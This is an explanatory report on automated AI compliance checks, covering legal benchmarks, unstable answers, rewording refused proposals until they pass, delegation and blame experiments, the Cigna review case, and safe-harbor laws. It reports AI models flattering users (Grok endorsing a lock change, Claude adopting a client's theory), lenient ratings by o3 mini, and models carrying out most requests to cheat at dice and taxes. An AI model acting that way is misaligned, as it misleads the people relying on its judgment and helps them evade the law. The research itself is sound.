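Many compliance questions have no court ruling to check a model's answer against, so researchers compare models with experts instead. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) used a model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, such as credit scorers and exam monitors. Many of the excerpts contained deliberate violations of the AI Act. Three legal experts and ten models rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely).

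Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median rating on all but 7 excerpts. Its agreement score was 0.863, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. o3 mini had the lowest score, 0.624.

The experts agreed with one another only moderately (0.651 on a similar scale). They gave one credit-scoring system ratings of 1, 5 and 5. One expert's ratings ran about 0.9 points low, and another's 0.6 points high. A median smooths out these individual quirks and is easier to match, so the result doesn't show that Gemini is better than a lawyer. But a firm that consults one lawyer gets an individual rating, not the median.

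### Questions that divide judges

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested models on 500 close federal appeals, each decided by two votes to one. They had a model summarize the facts and each side's best arguments, then asked three other models which side should win. They asked each model every question 20 times in identical words, with randomness set as low as possible.

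When asked the same question repeatedly, Claude 3.5 gave both possible answers at least once on 11 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50 percent. The models agreed with the court between 46 and 54 percent of the time, which is about the same as chance. A legal expert reviewed pairs of contradictory answers and found none of the analysis unsound; the answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument.

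These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. On a question this close, it is hard to call either answer a false pass. The danger is that a firm could get both answers and keep only the one it likes.

Models can also disagree because they read the same text differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 principles from the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide Claude. One principle requires a response to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Five models judged whether real chatbot conversations followed each principle. For 20 of the 56, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. This figure probably overstates how much models would disagree about ordinary regulations, because most statutes are more precise than these principles and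 a single dissenting model counted as disagreement.

The researchers then took the five most disputed principles and told the models how to read them. They used 12 strategies adapted from the ones judges apply to statutes, such as reading the words narrowly or reading them broadly in light of their purpose. Giving all five models the same strategy usually reduced disagreement, but it could also change the verdict. An exporter could therefore get more consistent answers, and more passes, by telling its software to read every export restriction narrowly.

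### The facts the asker leaves out

Someone asking in good faith can leave out the decisive fact, as the car dealer did when asking about a convenience fee. *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who consents to ChatGPT's terms of use. Most models will say the consent is valid. But if the user is a child under 13 in the European Union, the GDPR requires a guardian's authorization.

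Li and colleagues examined 1,228 test cases on the GDPR and the AI Act. They asked models about separate parts of each law, rather than for an overall verdict, and allowed answers such as "not sure". Nearly every case lacked a fact that could have affected the verdict. Some of those facts would probably have made no difference, since a model can be unsure about a provision that hardly matters. Still, this method produced more accurate verdicts than asking for one directly.

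*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask clients about missing facts, as a good lawyer would. The researchers turned 461 Chinese and American court cases into simulated clients, who described events as the winning or losing party might have seen them. A model could question the client for up to ten turns before writing a legal memo. Other models graded the results against the court record, and their grades closely matched those of human experts.

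GPT-5.5 did best of the 26 models, earning 58 percent of the available credit for asking the questions experts considered necessary and 56 percent for its legal reasoning. Models did worse with clients who were reluctant to talk or who deferred to the lawyer. Models had less trouble with clients who argued, perhaps because those clients volunteered more information. An employee who types two vague sentences into a compliance tool is more like the reluctant client.

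The asker can supply misleading law as well as incomplete facts. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave models questions about how European laws affect one another, along with source texts they had subtly altered, for example by changing the date a law took effect or the scope of an exception. The instructions allowed the models to disregard misleading material, but the models tended to rely on it anyway, and larger models were more susceptible. A firm could unintentionally get a false pass by attaching an outdated internal memo to its question.

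### The answer the asker wants

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favor what the user believes or wants over accuracy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes it from politeness and from honest agreement. A manager who writes "We need to close on Friday, so please confirm this structure is fine" makes the preferred answer obvious without saying anything false.

In *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, one user had changed the locks to keep out someone suspected of selling family property. The user asked Grok 4.6 to say that the lock change was proportionate. The model agreed immediately and treated the suspicion as fact. Later in the conversation, it helped the user plan apologies.

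Sycophancy can be harder to see in legal work. One of Zhang and colleagues' simulated clients believed an employer had underpaid their wages. Claude Opus 4.6 gathered 95 percent of the relevant facts, and its memo included only what the conversation supported. But it adopted the client's theory without first establishing whether any contract or policy entitled the client to the disputed bonus, and it earned no credit for resolving the legal issues. A compliance memo could likewise have support for every sentence and still leave the main question unexamined.

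Poor reasoning could produce the same mistake without any tendency to please, and the memo alone isn't enough to tell which was responsible. Errors that mostly favor one side are a clearer sign of bias. In Marino and colleagues' test, o3 mini rated compliance higher than the experts did on 54 percent of the excerpts and lower on only 2 percent, even though the instructions were meant to discourage agreeableness. GPT-5's errors were almost balanced, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly stricter than the experts. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh made it less lenient but also less accurate in other respects.

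So leniency varies between models, as a firm shopping for a lenient product would hope.

### Asking again

Suppose a firm's staff make 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are unlawful. The check catches 90 percent of the unlawful ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the lawful ones. After one round, 855 lawful and 10 unlawful proposals have passed. Staff then reword each flagged proposal and resubmit it up to three times. For now, assume that each try has the same odds as the first, regardless of earlier refusals.

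| Tries allowed | Lawful proposals passed, of 900 | Unlawful proposals passed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 855 | 10 |
| 2 | 898 | 19 |
| 3 | 900 | 27 |
| 4 | 900 | 34 |

An unlawful proposal has a 0.9 chance of refusal on each try, so the chance that all four tries will be refused is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. The other 34 percent of unlawful proposals get through, more than three times the 10 percent that would with a single try, even though the software is equally accurate on each try.

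The second try approves 43 lawful proposals that were wrongly refused the first time and 9 unlawful ones, so it does more good than harm, at least by count. By the fourth try, almost no lawful proposals are left to approve, and nearly every new approval is a mistake. A firm could therefore allow one resubmission and have a person review anything refused twice.

In reality, the tries are not independent. If a model refuses a plan because it involves paying an official, the payment will still be there next time. In experiments where models repeatedly judged the same material, their verdicts varied more on some items than on others. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times each. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 pairs and varied on the other 10. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two smaller models changed their verdicts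 about 14 percent of the time on average, but never on roughly 30 percent of the questions and about half the time on a few. Neither experiment involved law, though Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also found that models' answers varied on some legal questions and not on others.

Suppose the model always refuses 80 of the unlawful proposals, while the other 20 are close calls that each have an even chance of passing. The first round still passes 10, but after four tries about 19 have passed instead of 34, because only the close calls can ever pass. If the model passed the same 10 every time and refused the same 90, asking again would get no more through. As long as each proposal keeps the same odds on every try, the total after four tries must fall between 10 and 34.

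Rewording can push the total higher, because a new version may have a better chance of passing. A refusal often comes with a reason, so staff know what to revise. If each new version of a refused proposal had a 30 percent chance of passing, 69 of the 100 unlawful proposals would pass by the fourth try. The check has constrained the firm if staff change the plan itself, for example by dropping the payment to an official, but it has only given them cover if they keep the payment and relabel it a "facilitation expense".

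Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, measured how much the wording of a question alone changes AI legal judgments. They gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes and asked in nine ways whether the policy covered the loss. One version asked "yes or no", another "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the person was covered. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model found the loss covered under at least one wording and not covered under at least one other. The researchers warn that this invites "prompt shopping", or rewording a question until the model gives the desired answer.

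That result probably exaggerates the problem for current products, because most of the models were small, all of them are old, and some questions contained double negatives that would confuse people too. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in about half of the disputes, but someone who keeps rewording a question to get a favorable answer needs only one.

Staff can also take a refused proposal to a different model. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), researchers reworded safety policies without changing their meaning, and the four models tested changed their verdicts on largely different items. A second model may therefore approve what the first refused. But models also share many errors. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 each agreed with the court slightly more than half the time. They agreed with each other 79 percent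 of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if their errors had been unrelated. The summaries may explain part of this, since any slant in them would have affected both models.

*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) suggests guarding against slanted questions by asking several models and comparing their answers. This works if the person asking reports every answer, but reporting only the favorable one is another way of shopping for the judgment they want.

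### What a friendly lawyer can't offer

People could shop for legal opinions long before AI. A client can describe a plan to four lawyers and ask only the most agreeable one for a letter, which won't mention the other three.

An AI check can leave a better record. If the firm's system keeps every query, an investigator can see that the proposal failed three times, read each refusal, and find which words changed before it passed. A pass with that history may hurt the firm more than it helps. But staff can rehearse on a public chatbot and enter only the successful version into the official system, whose log will then show a single query that passed.

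A model is also much easier to test than a lawyer. A lawyer who spent ten minutes on each of Hu and colleagues' 106,009 cases would need almost nine years of full-time work, and the results would be a poor guide to another lawyer's judgments. A firm can run the same version of a model, with the same instructions, on every case. It can then check whether false passes are more common for particular departments, and resubmit the refused cases to see how many eventually pass. The model won't always answer the same question the same way, but the firm can measure how often its answers differ. Giving the model more context may also make its answers more consistent. *From Regulation to Implementation* (2026) had models write GDPR compliance documents repeatedly, and several, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, became much more consistent when they had the fullest context.

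Repetition can also make a check stricter. Suppose the firm in the example ran every proposal twice and approved only those that passed both times. If the two answers were independent, only 1 of the 100 unlawful proposals would get through instead of 10, but the check would hold up about 88 lawful proposals instead of 45. If 20 of the unlawful proposals were close calls, 5 would get through. But if the model approved the same 10 violations every time, a second run would stop none of them. The firm would discover those errors only by testing the model on cases whose answers it already knew.

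## Human sign-off, blame and conduct when a machine has approved

Even an accurate check can do harm if people stop thinking for themselves once it approves their actions, or if others stop holding them responsible. The fifth premise of the argument for drift is that at least one of these happens. Each needs its own evidence, because a manager with a machine's approval might escape blame without behaving any worse, or behave worse and still take all the blame.

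Most of the relevant experiments are about delegation, in which someone hands over the act itself. A compliance check usually just approves an act that a person then carries out, so the results apply only partly.

### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid 597 Americans to report die rolls. Each participant saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report for them.

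| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| Through a program, writing a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| Through a program, choosing the examples it learned from | About 50% |
| Through a program, setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

In a second experiment, with 801 people, everyone outside the self-reporting group could choose whether to delegate. About half of them did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first experiment. Köbis and colleagues argue that writing a rule such as "if the roll is 2, report 6" forces people to spell out the lie, while turning a dial toward profit lets them avoid saying what they want. A manager who asks a software vendor to "reduce friction" can avoid saying it in much the same way.

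The 15 percent figure may exaggerate the effect. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so a person who turned it at random would have been counted as honest about 14 percent of the time. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead.

In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions were requests to cheat, and people asked the model to cheat no more often than they asked the human. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a tax on earnings, participants wanted human agents to declare 85 percent of the earnings and machines to declare 83 percent.

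The human and AI agents differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 60 percent in the tax experiment and 95 percent in the dice experiment. These models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often.

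People also use other people as cover. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got much less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing. Participants tended to pick the agents who gave the least, so they never had to tell anyone to be selfish. Similarly, a firm that tries three compliance products and buys the most lenient one doesn't have to tell anyone to be lenient.

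Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation improved behavior in a game where players contribute money to avert a loss to the whole group. However, a firm tempted to break the law usually expects to profit at someone else's expense, so its situation is closer to the die rolls and the sharing games.

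### Who takes the punishment

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, had one student in a group of four choose how to split 20 points. The split could be equal, with 5 points each, or unequal, with 9 each for the chooser and a partner and 1 each for the other two. The chooser could also hand the decision to the partner. Afterward, one of the other two could give up a point to take as many as seven away from the others.

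Choosers who made the unequal split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. When they let the partner decide and the partner made the same split, they lost only 1.31 points and the partner lost 3.96. The pattern stayed the same over ten rounds.

Escaping punishment was also a reason to delegate. When punishment was possible, 56 percent of choosers handed over the decision, compared with 17 percent when it was not. So less blame can lead to worse conduct.

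In another version, choosers could leave the decision to a computerized die that had a 40 percent chance of picking the unequal split. Participants took 2.98 points from choosers who got the unequal split this way, over a third less than the 4.64 they took from those who chose it directly. They punished the die-rollers less even though, as Bartling and Fischbacher reason, chance can't be responsible for anything, so the chooser should take all the blame.

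In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) gave 149 people at a German university a set of logic puzzles. Each participant then decided whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another person's pay. The agent was a human for about half of them and an equally accurate algorithm for the rest. The person affected could then raise or lower the decider's pay by up to 40 units.

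In the machine group, after a wrong answer, people who had used their own work received 8.53 units on average, and people who had delegated to the algorithm received 12.96. In the human group the figures were 7.29 and 8.26, a difference that could easily be chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may make it easier to avoid punishment, but they didn't test whether delegating helped more in the machine group than in the human group. Their published figures imply that a gap this big between the two benefits would arise by chance about one time in five. The experiment also didn't involve wrongdoing, since participants only got a puzzle wrong or trusted an agent that did.

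Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, seem to find the reverse. In four studies, about 1,800 participants judged a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. Nobody could tell which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility if the other member was an AI than if it was a person, even when they imagined being that human. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to a belief that an AI has little freedom to act differently.

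The two results can both be true, because the studies compare different things. A loan officer who works with an AI may get more blame than one who works with a colleague, but less than one who acts alone. The wider research is also mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one study in which people blamed an automated driver less than its human partner when both made errors, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. It also cites a survey in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people who read one set of stories about a hack put most of the blame on whoever carried it out, human or AI. If that holds for compliance, a manager who commits a violation that software approved would still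 take most of the blame.

### Approval instead of delegation

The experiment closest to a pass from an automated compliance check comes from Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* Participants could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a climate charity. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4 that encouraged one choice or the other. A separate group of 633 Americans then saw what each participant had chosen and what kind of advice they had read, and could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish them. Each point spent took three from the participant.

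Participants spent an average of 5.41 points to punish people who had kept everything after receiving no advice. They spent 4.34, about 20 percent less, if the person had been advised to be selfish, and 6.12 if the person had ignored advice to be generous. Whether the advice came from a person or the AI made no difference to the punishment, although participants held selfish people more responsible when it came from the AI.

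A manager who acts after an automated check passes resembles someone who took the selfish advice, and one who overrides a flag resembles someone who ignored the generous advice. The comparison is imperfect because the advice urged people to act without certifying that the act was allowed, and keeping the money broke no rule.

Evidence from medicine suggests that a false pass may help even less. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for a patient with bleeding in the brain:

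| What jurors heard about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

According to 2 Minute Medicine, jurors were equally likely to side with the radiologist whether the AI agreed or there was no AI, so the gap between 56 and 50 percent probably means little. An AI's mistaken all-clear therefore gave the radiologist almost no protection until jurors knew its error rate. By analogy, a firm with published test results for its compliance software might get more cover from a pass than a firm that only says it used software. Some of that cover would be deserved, since trusting a tool is more reasonable when it is rarely wrong.

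Two other findings suggest why a pass might matter. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), people were more willing to have an AI check whether others followed moral rules than to have it make moral decisions. When asked why, 35 percent of those considering the checking role mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18 percent of those considering the deciding role. They may not realize that the firm under review often chose the AI. *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports that people judged the same behavior more harshly after learning it was illegal. A finding that an act is legal might soften their judgment, but that doesn't necessarily follow.

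The nearest evidence on conduct is an experiment described by UniDistance, a Swiss university. Participants divided money under a legal rule that prescribed either a selfish or a generous split, and they could pay a little for information that might excuse breaking the rule. They looked for less information when there was a rule, whatever it prescribed. People who have read "compliant" on a screen may similarly stop asking questions, although a passed check only permits an action, while the rule in the experiment prescribed one.

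No published experiment appears to have directly tested the effect of a pass from compliance software. Such an experiment could give participants a profitable option that breaks a stated rule in some rounds, and have software tell a random half of them, sometimes wrongly, that the option is allowed. Comparing how often each half took the forbidden option would measure the effect on conduct. A separate group, told whether each offender had a pass, could decide how much to punish them. For now, the claim that a pass makes people careless rests mostly on analogy. The claim that people with a pass are blamed less has somewhat better support, but the effect looks modest and depends on what people know about the software.

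### What happens when a person has to sign

The usual remedy is to require a human to approve the machine's recommendations. Köbis and colleagues' results offer some support for this, because most of their human agents refused to cheat fully when told to. But those agents received an explicit instruction to lie, whereas a reviewer of compliance software sees a finding that everything is in order and has to notice if it's wrong.

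Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for such oversight. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some insist that officials be free to override the software, and some require that human involvement be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume people can reliably spot an algorithm's mistakes, which research shows they mostly can't. The policies also make matters worse by reassuring the public. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a human is supposedly watching it, and when it fails, the agency can blame the human, who serves as a "moral crumple zone".

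Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting one, and to produce evidence that its staff can oversee it in practice. The public could then review the justification and the evidence.

Much of the relevant research concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested scores that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists gave the correct score about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 45 percent. These specialists could examine the evidence directly, which many compliance reviewers cannot do.

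People don't always defer, though. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a software glitch had shown staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones, even when overriding the software required a supervisor's approval. The call itself and the family's records gave them other grounds for doubting a score.

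### Cigna's doctors

Health insurers in the United States can refuse to pay for treatment that isn't medically necessary, but under many states' laws a doctor is expected to make that judgment. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong (ProPublica, March 2023), describes how the insurer Cigna handled these decisions.

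Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which it would pay for the treatment. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. According to internal records ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said they could sign off on 50 at a time without opening the patients' files.

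At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 80 doctors for the two months. Much of the saving from the software therefore depended on the doctors not reading the files.

PxDx judged medical necessity, not legality, so it wasn't a compliance check. It is relevant here because of the doctors' signatures, which let Cigna say that a doctor had made each decision.

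Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx is simple software for matching codes, not AI, and helps the company pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. This defense has some merit. If a claim plainly falls outside a published policy, a doctor may learn little from the patient's file, and signing such claims in batches would do no harm.

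It is hard to know which claims those are. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test, and an outside reviewer found the test medically necessary. We can't judge from one case how often this happened, and appeals wouldn't help much, because Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal. Patients may also have to pay the bill if a claim is denied after treatment.

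Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They argued that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director and that the software had in effect made that decision. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed parts of the suit but let others go ahead, including claims based on that promise. A judge must assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling didn't decide whether Cigna's doctors had reviewed the insurance claims properly. But it suggests that a signature may not satisfy a requirement for human judgment if nobody exercised any.

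California tightened its own rule in January 2025, when a state law took effect that bars health insurers from letting AI deny care as medically unnecessary. The law requires a qualified clinician to make the decision but doesn't set a minimum time the clinician must spend on it.

### When a signature is worth having

Suppose compliance software wrongly passes 10 unlawful proposals, and a reviewer who reads a file properly catches 8 out of 10 such mistakes. If the reviewer reads every file, about 2 unlawful proposals get through. If the reviewer has time to read only one file in ten and signs the rest unread, about 9 get through, each with the reviewer's approval as well as the software's.

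A second approval can reduce blame even when it changes nothing. In a follow-up to Bernstein's study, the AI flagged a scan and the radiologist still missed the bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75 percent of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault when he or she had looked at the scan once, but only 53 percent did when the radiologist had looked twice. Penn State notes that the researchers didn't explore why. Jurors may reasonably have taken the second look as a sign of care. But a company's log can show two reviews even if each took two seconds, so a court should ask how long each one lasted.

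Reviewers need information as well as time. A reviewer who sees only the word "passed" can't tell that somebody entered $9 million where the law required the market price. The reviewer needs to see the facts that staff entered, the earlier versions of the proposal and any previous refusals. Ideally, the reviewer should also record a judgment before seeing the software's.

The reviewer also needs the authority to stop the action. The acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities asked DOGE to spare some grants, DOGE refused, and the termination letters went out under his name anyway. His signature made the decision look like the agency's own without giving him any control over it.

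Finally, refusing must not be harder or riskier for the reviewer than agreeing. Refusing can mean writing extra sentences, as anyone who wanted to keep a regulation had to do in SweetREX, or it can mean missing a bonus or angering a sales director. Reviewers may also fear lawsuits. A radiologist who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong faces a much less sympathetic jury, so it is safer to agree with the AI even when it seems mistaken. This pressure discourages compliance reviewers from releasing a proposal the software flagged, which may be useful, but it also discourages them from stopping one it passed, because if they are wrong they will have held up lawful business.

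A firm can test whether its reviewers meet these conditions by mixing a few proposals it knows are unlawful into the ones the software has approved each month, and marking them as approved too. If reviewers sign nearly all of the unlawful proposals, their signatures aren't constraining anyone. The firm would then have to give reviewers fewer files or more power, or stop telling regulators that a human checks every decision.

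## Legal protection for firms that use approved checks, and its conditions

When a pass helps a firm, it usually does so through rules that nobody wrote with AI in mind, such as negligence law or sentencing credit. A legislature could instead promise protection in advance to firms that use compliance software a regulator has approved. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest three strengths of protection:

- Regulators might inspect the firm less often or less intrusively.
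- In an enforcement case, a court might presume that the firm complied with the law while it was using the software. The regulator could rebut the presumption with evidence.
- Proper use of the software might be conclusive evidence of reasonable care, so nobody could sue the firm for negligence.

O'Keefe and Frazier would protect only firms that use the software properly. A firm would lose protection if it gave the software incomplete or misleading information, or knowingly manipulated it to get a false pass. Ideally, the software would also be hard to manipulate. Regulators would need to be confident that the software achieves the intended safety results in real use. They might also wait to offer protection until several vendors had suitable products, so that no vendor could charge monopoly prices.

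These safeguards exclude obvious fraud, but it's less clear how they apply to staff who describe a plan truthfully and reword it until it passes. The firm can say the staff were clarifying the plan. A strict ban on incomplete information would catch them, but also almost everyone else. Li and colleagues found that nearly all their test cases lacked a fact that could have affected the verdict.

The preference for several vendors encourages competition, which keeps prices down, but vendors can also compete on leniency if firms choose among approved products. New York's vehicle inspection stations, for example, passed more cars when they had more competitors nearby.

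### How much each protection is worth

Suppose a factory can gain $30,000 from a violation that carries a $200,000 penalty, and inspectors discover 20 percent of such violations. The expected penalty is $40,000, so the violation doesn't pay. If the factory installs approved software and the regulator halves its inspections, the chance of discovery might fall to 10 percent. The expected penalty is then $20,000, and the violation pays unless the software prevents it.

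Fewer inspections also make it harder for the regulator to find out whether the software works. But a regulator can restore inspections quickly, and victims can still sue. Toffel and Short's results suggest that regulators can sometimes safely reduce scrutiny of firms that report their own violations, but installing software is a weaker signal than reporting. A regulator could cut routine inspections but keep some random ones, and compare what inspectors find at factories with and without the software.

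The value of a presumption depends on how much evidence it takes to rebut it. Regulators usually have to prove a violation anyway, so a presumption that any credible evidence could rebut would change little. Suppose instead that rebutting it takes strong evidence, which lowers the regulator's chance of winning a typical case from 80 to 50 percent. The expected penalty then falls by 37.5 percent, about as much as Company A saved through sentencing credit. The firm also holds most of the evidence, and if it kept few records, the regulator may never find the mistake.

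Conclusive protection would apply even when evidence clearly showed the software was wrong. Suppose a firm learns that an approved product has a defect that will probably cause $400,000 in injuries and would cost $100,000 to fix. Fixing it saves the firm money if victims can sue, but if they can't, the firm has a financial reason to leave the defect alone unless it fears regulators or bad publicity. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny protection to firms that mislead the software, but they don't address firms that later discover its mistake. A legislature could close that gap by ending protection once the firm has reason to doubt the software's result.

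All three protections therefore make breaking the law less risky for firms, but none makes an ineffective check easier to recognize. If firms can also choose their own software and reword refused plans, some of the protection will go to firms with lenient software and staff who keep rewording plans until they pass. Conclusive protection carries the greatest risk because a court couldn't correct any of this afterward.

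### What legislatures have done

The closest existing laws and bills protect companies that develop or use AI systems, but none protects a firm on the grounds that an AI check approved its conduct. They are still useful comparisons because each specifies what a company must do to earn protection and how much protection it gets.

| Rule | What earns protection | Protection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
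| EU AI Act | Following an official European standard | Presumption that the AI system meets the Act's requirements | Law, with parts delayed |
| Texas HB 149 | Discovering one's own violation in certain ways | No liability for that violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Complying with the law's detailed duties | Presumption of reasonable care | Replaced |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Fixing a violation within 60 days | Usually no enforcement action | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |
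| California SB 813, early version | Certification by a private body | Complete defense to most injury claims | Abandoned |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a high-risk AI system meets its requirements if the system conforms to a harmonized standard, a technical standard written by European standards bodies at the European Commission's request. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, and authorities can still demand changes to a compliant system that endangers people. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can also use an approved code of practice to "demonstrate compliance", which O'Keefe and Frazier cite as an analogy for their proposal. EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay implementing the Act, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

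Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that AI systems can keep up with AI regulation only if algorithms continuously steer them toward compliance. If they are right, a developer would probably cite an algorithm's findings to show that it had followed a standard, even though passing a software check is not the same as following the standard.

According to Mondaq, a company in Texas is not liable for a violation it discovers through feedback, testing or state agency guidelines, or through a risk review if it substantially complies with a recognized framework for managing AI risks. It is also not liable when someone else misuses its AI. Even without a defense, a company gets 60 days to fix a violation, but it must document the fix and update its policies to prevent further violations.

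A company can't qualify for the Texas self-discovery defense with a check that wrongly reports compliance, because the defense requires it to find a violation. But the defense may not matter much. Ferraro and Saber (2025) explain in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* that the law prohibits only a few intentional harms, and a company that intends a harm rarely needs a test to discover it.

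Colorado first offered companies legal protection, then mostly withdrew it. Its 2024 law required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies that complied with its detailed rules were presumed to have taken reasonable care. IRMI explains that companies also had a defense if they could prove that they had discovered and fixed a violation and followed a recognized risk framework. Rice (2026), in *SB 189*, shows that the replacement bill removed both the presumption and the defense. But it also removed the required risk policies and impact assessments, and the duty of reasonable care itself, so companies no longer needed protection from that duty.

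Under the final text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), using automated technology in a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan, is no defense to liability, and complying with the act is no defense to breaking other laws. A lender could probably still show a court the results of a bias test as evidence of care, where care is relevant, because the act doesn't mention that kind of evidence. The act excludes technology used for money-laundering controls, sanctions compliance and fraud prevention, so it doesn't apply to many of the automated compliance checks that banks run now. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's own requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and a company gets 60 days to fix a violation if a fix seems possible.

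### The rise and fall of California's certification defense

California came closest to giving companies immunity for passing a check. In the version of SB 813 that state senator Jerry McNerney put forward in March 2025, the attorney general would designate private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, its developer and the companies that used it would have a complete defense against any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

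The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) sets out arguments on both sides. Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, said that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies, but that independent experts could keep standards current. McNerney wanted to raise safety standards without burying developers in "endless red tape". Certification was voluntary, so the defense also gave developers a reason to accept outside scrutiny. The committee suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be reason enough without the defense.

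Consumer lawyers replied that a company can already tell a court that it met a good standard. Immunity therefore matters most when the standard is bad, and then the victims bear the losses from the certifier's mistake. This is a strong objection to any conclusive protection, including O'Keefe and Frazier's.

The committee also imagined a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. Companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, since what they found might show that they had caused harm intentionally. Certifiers competing for customers would have a reason to lower their standards. Certifiers would also audit their own independence from the AI industry, and the bill's worst penalty for them was losing their designation. Fathom,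 the organization sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

Business groups opposed the bill for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to vague terms such as "heightened care" and to keeping industry out of the certifying organizations.

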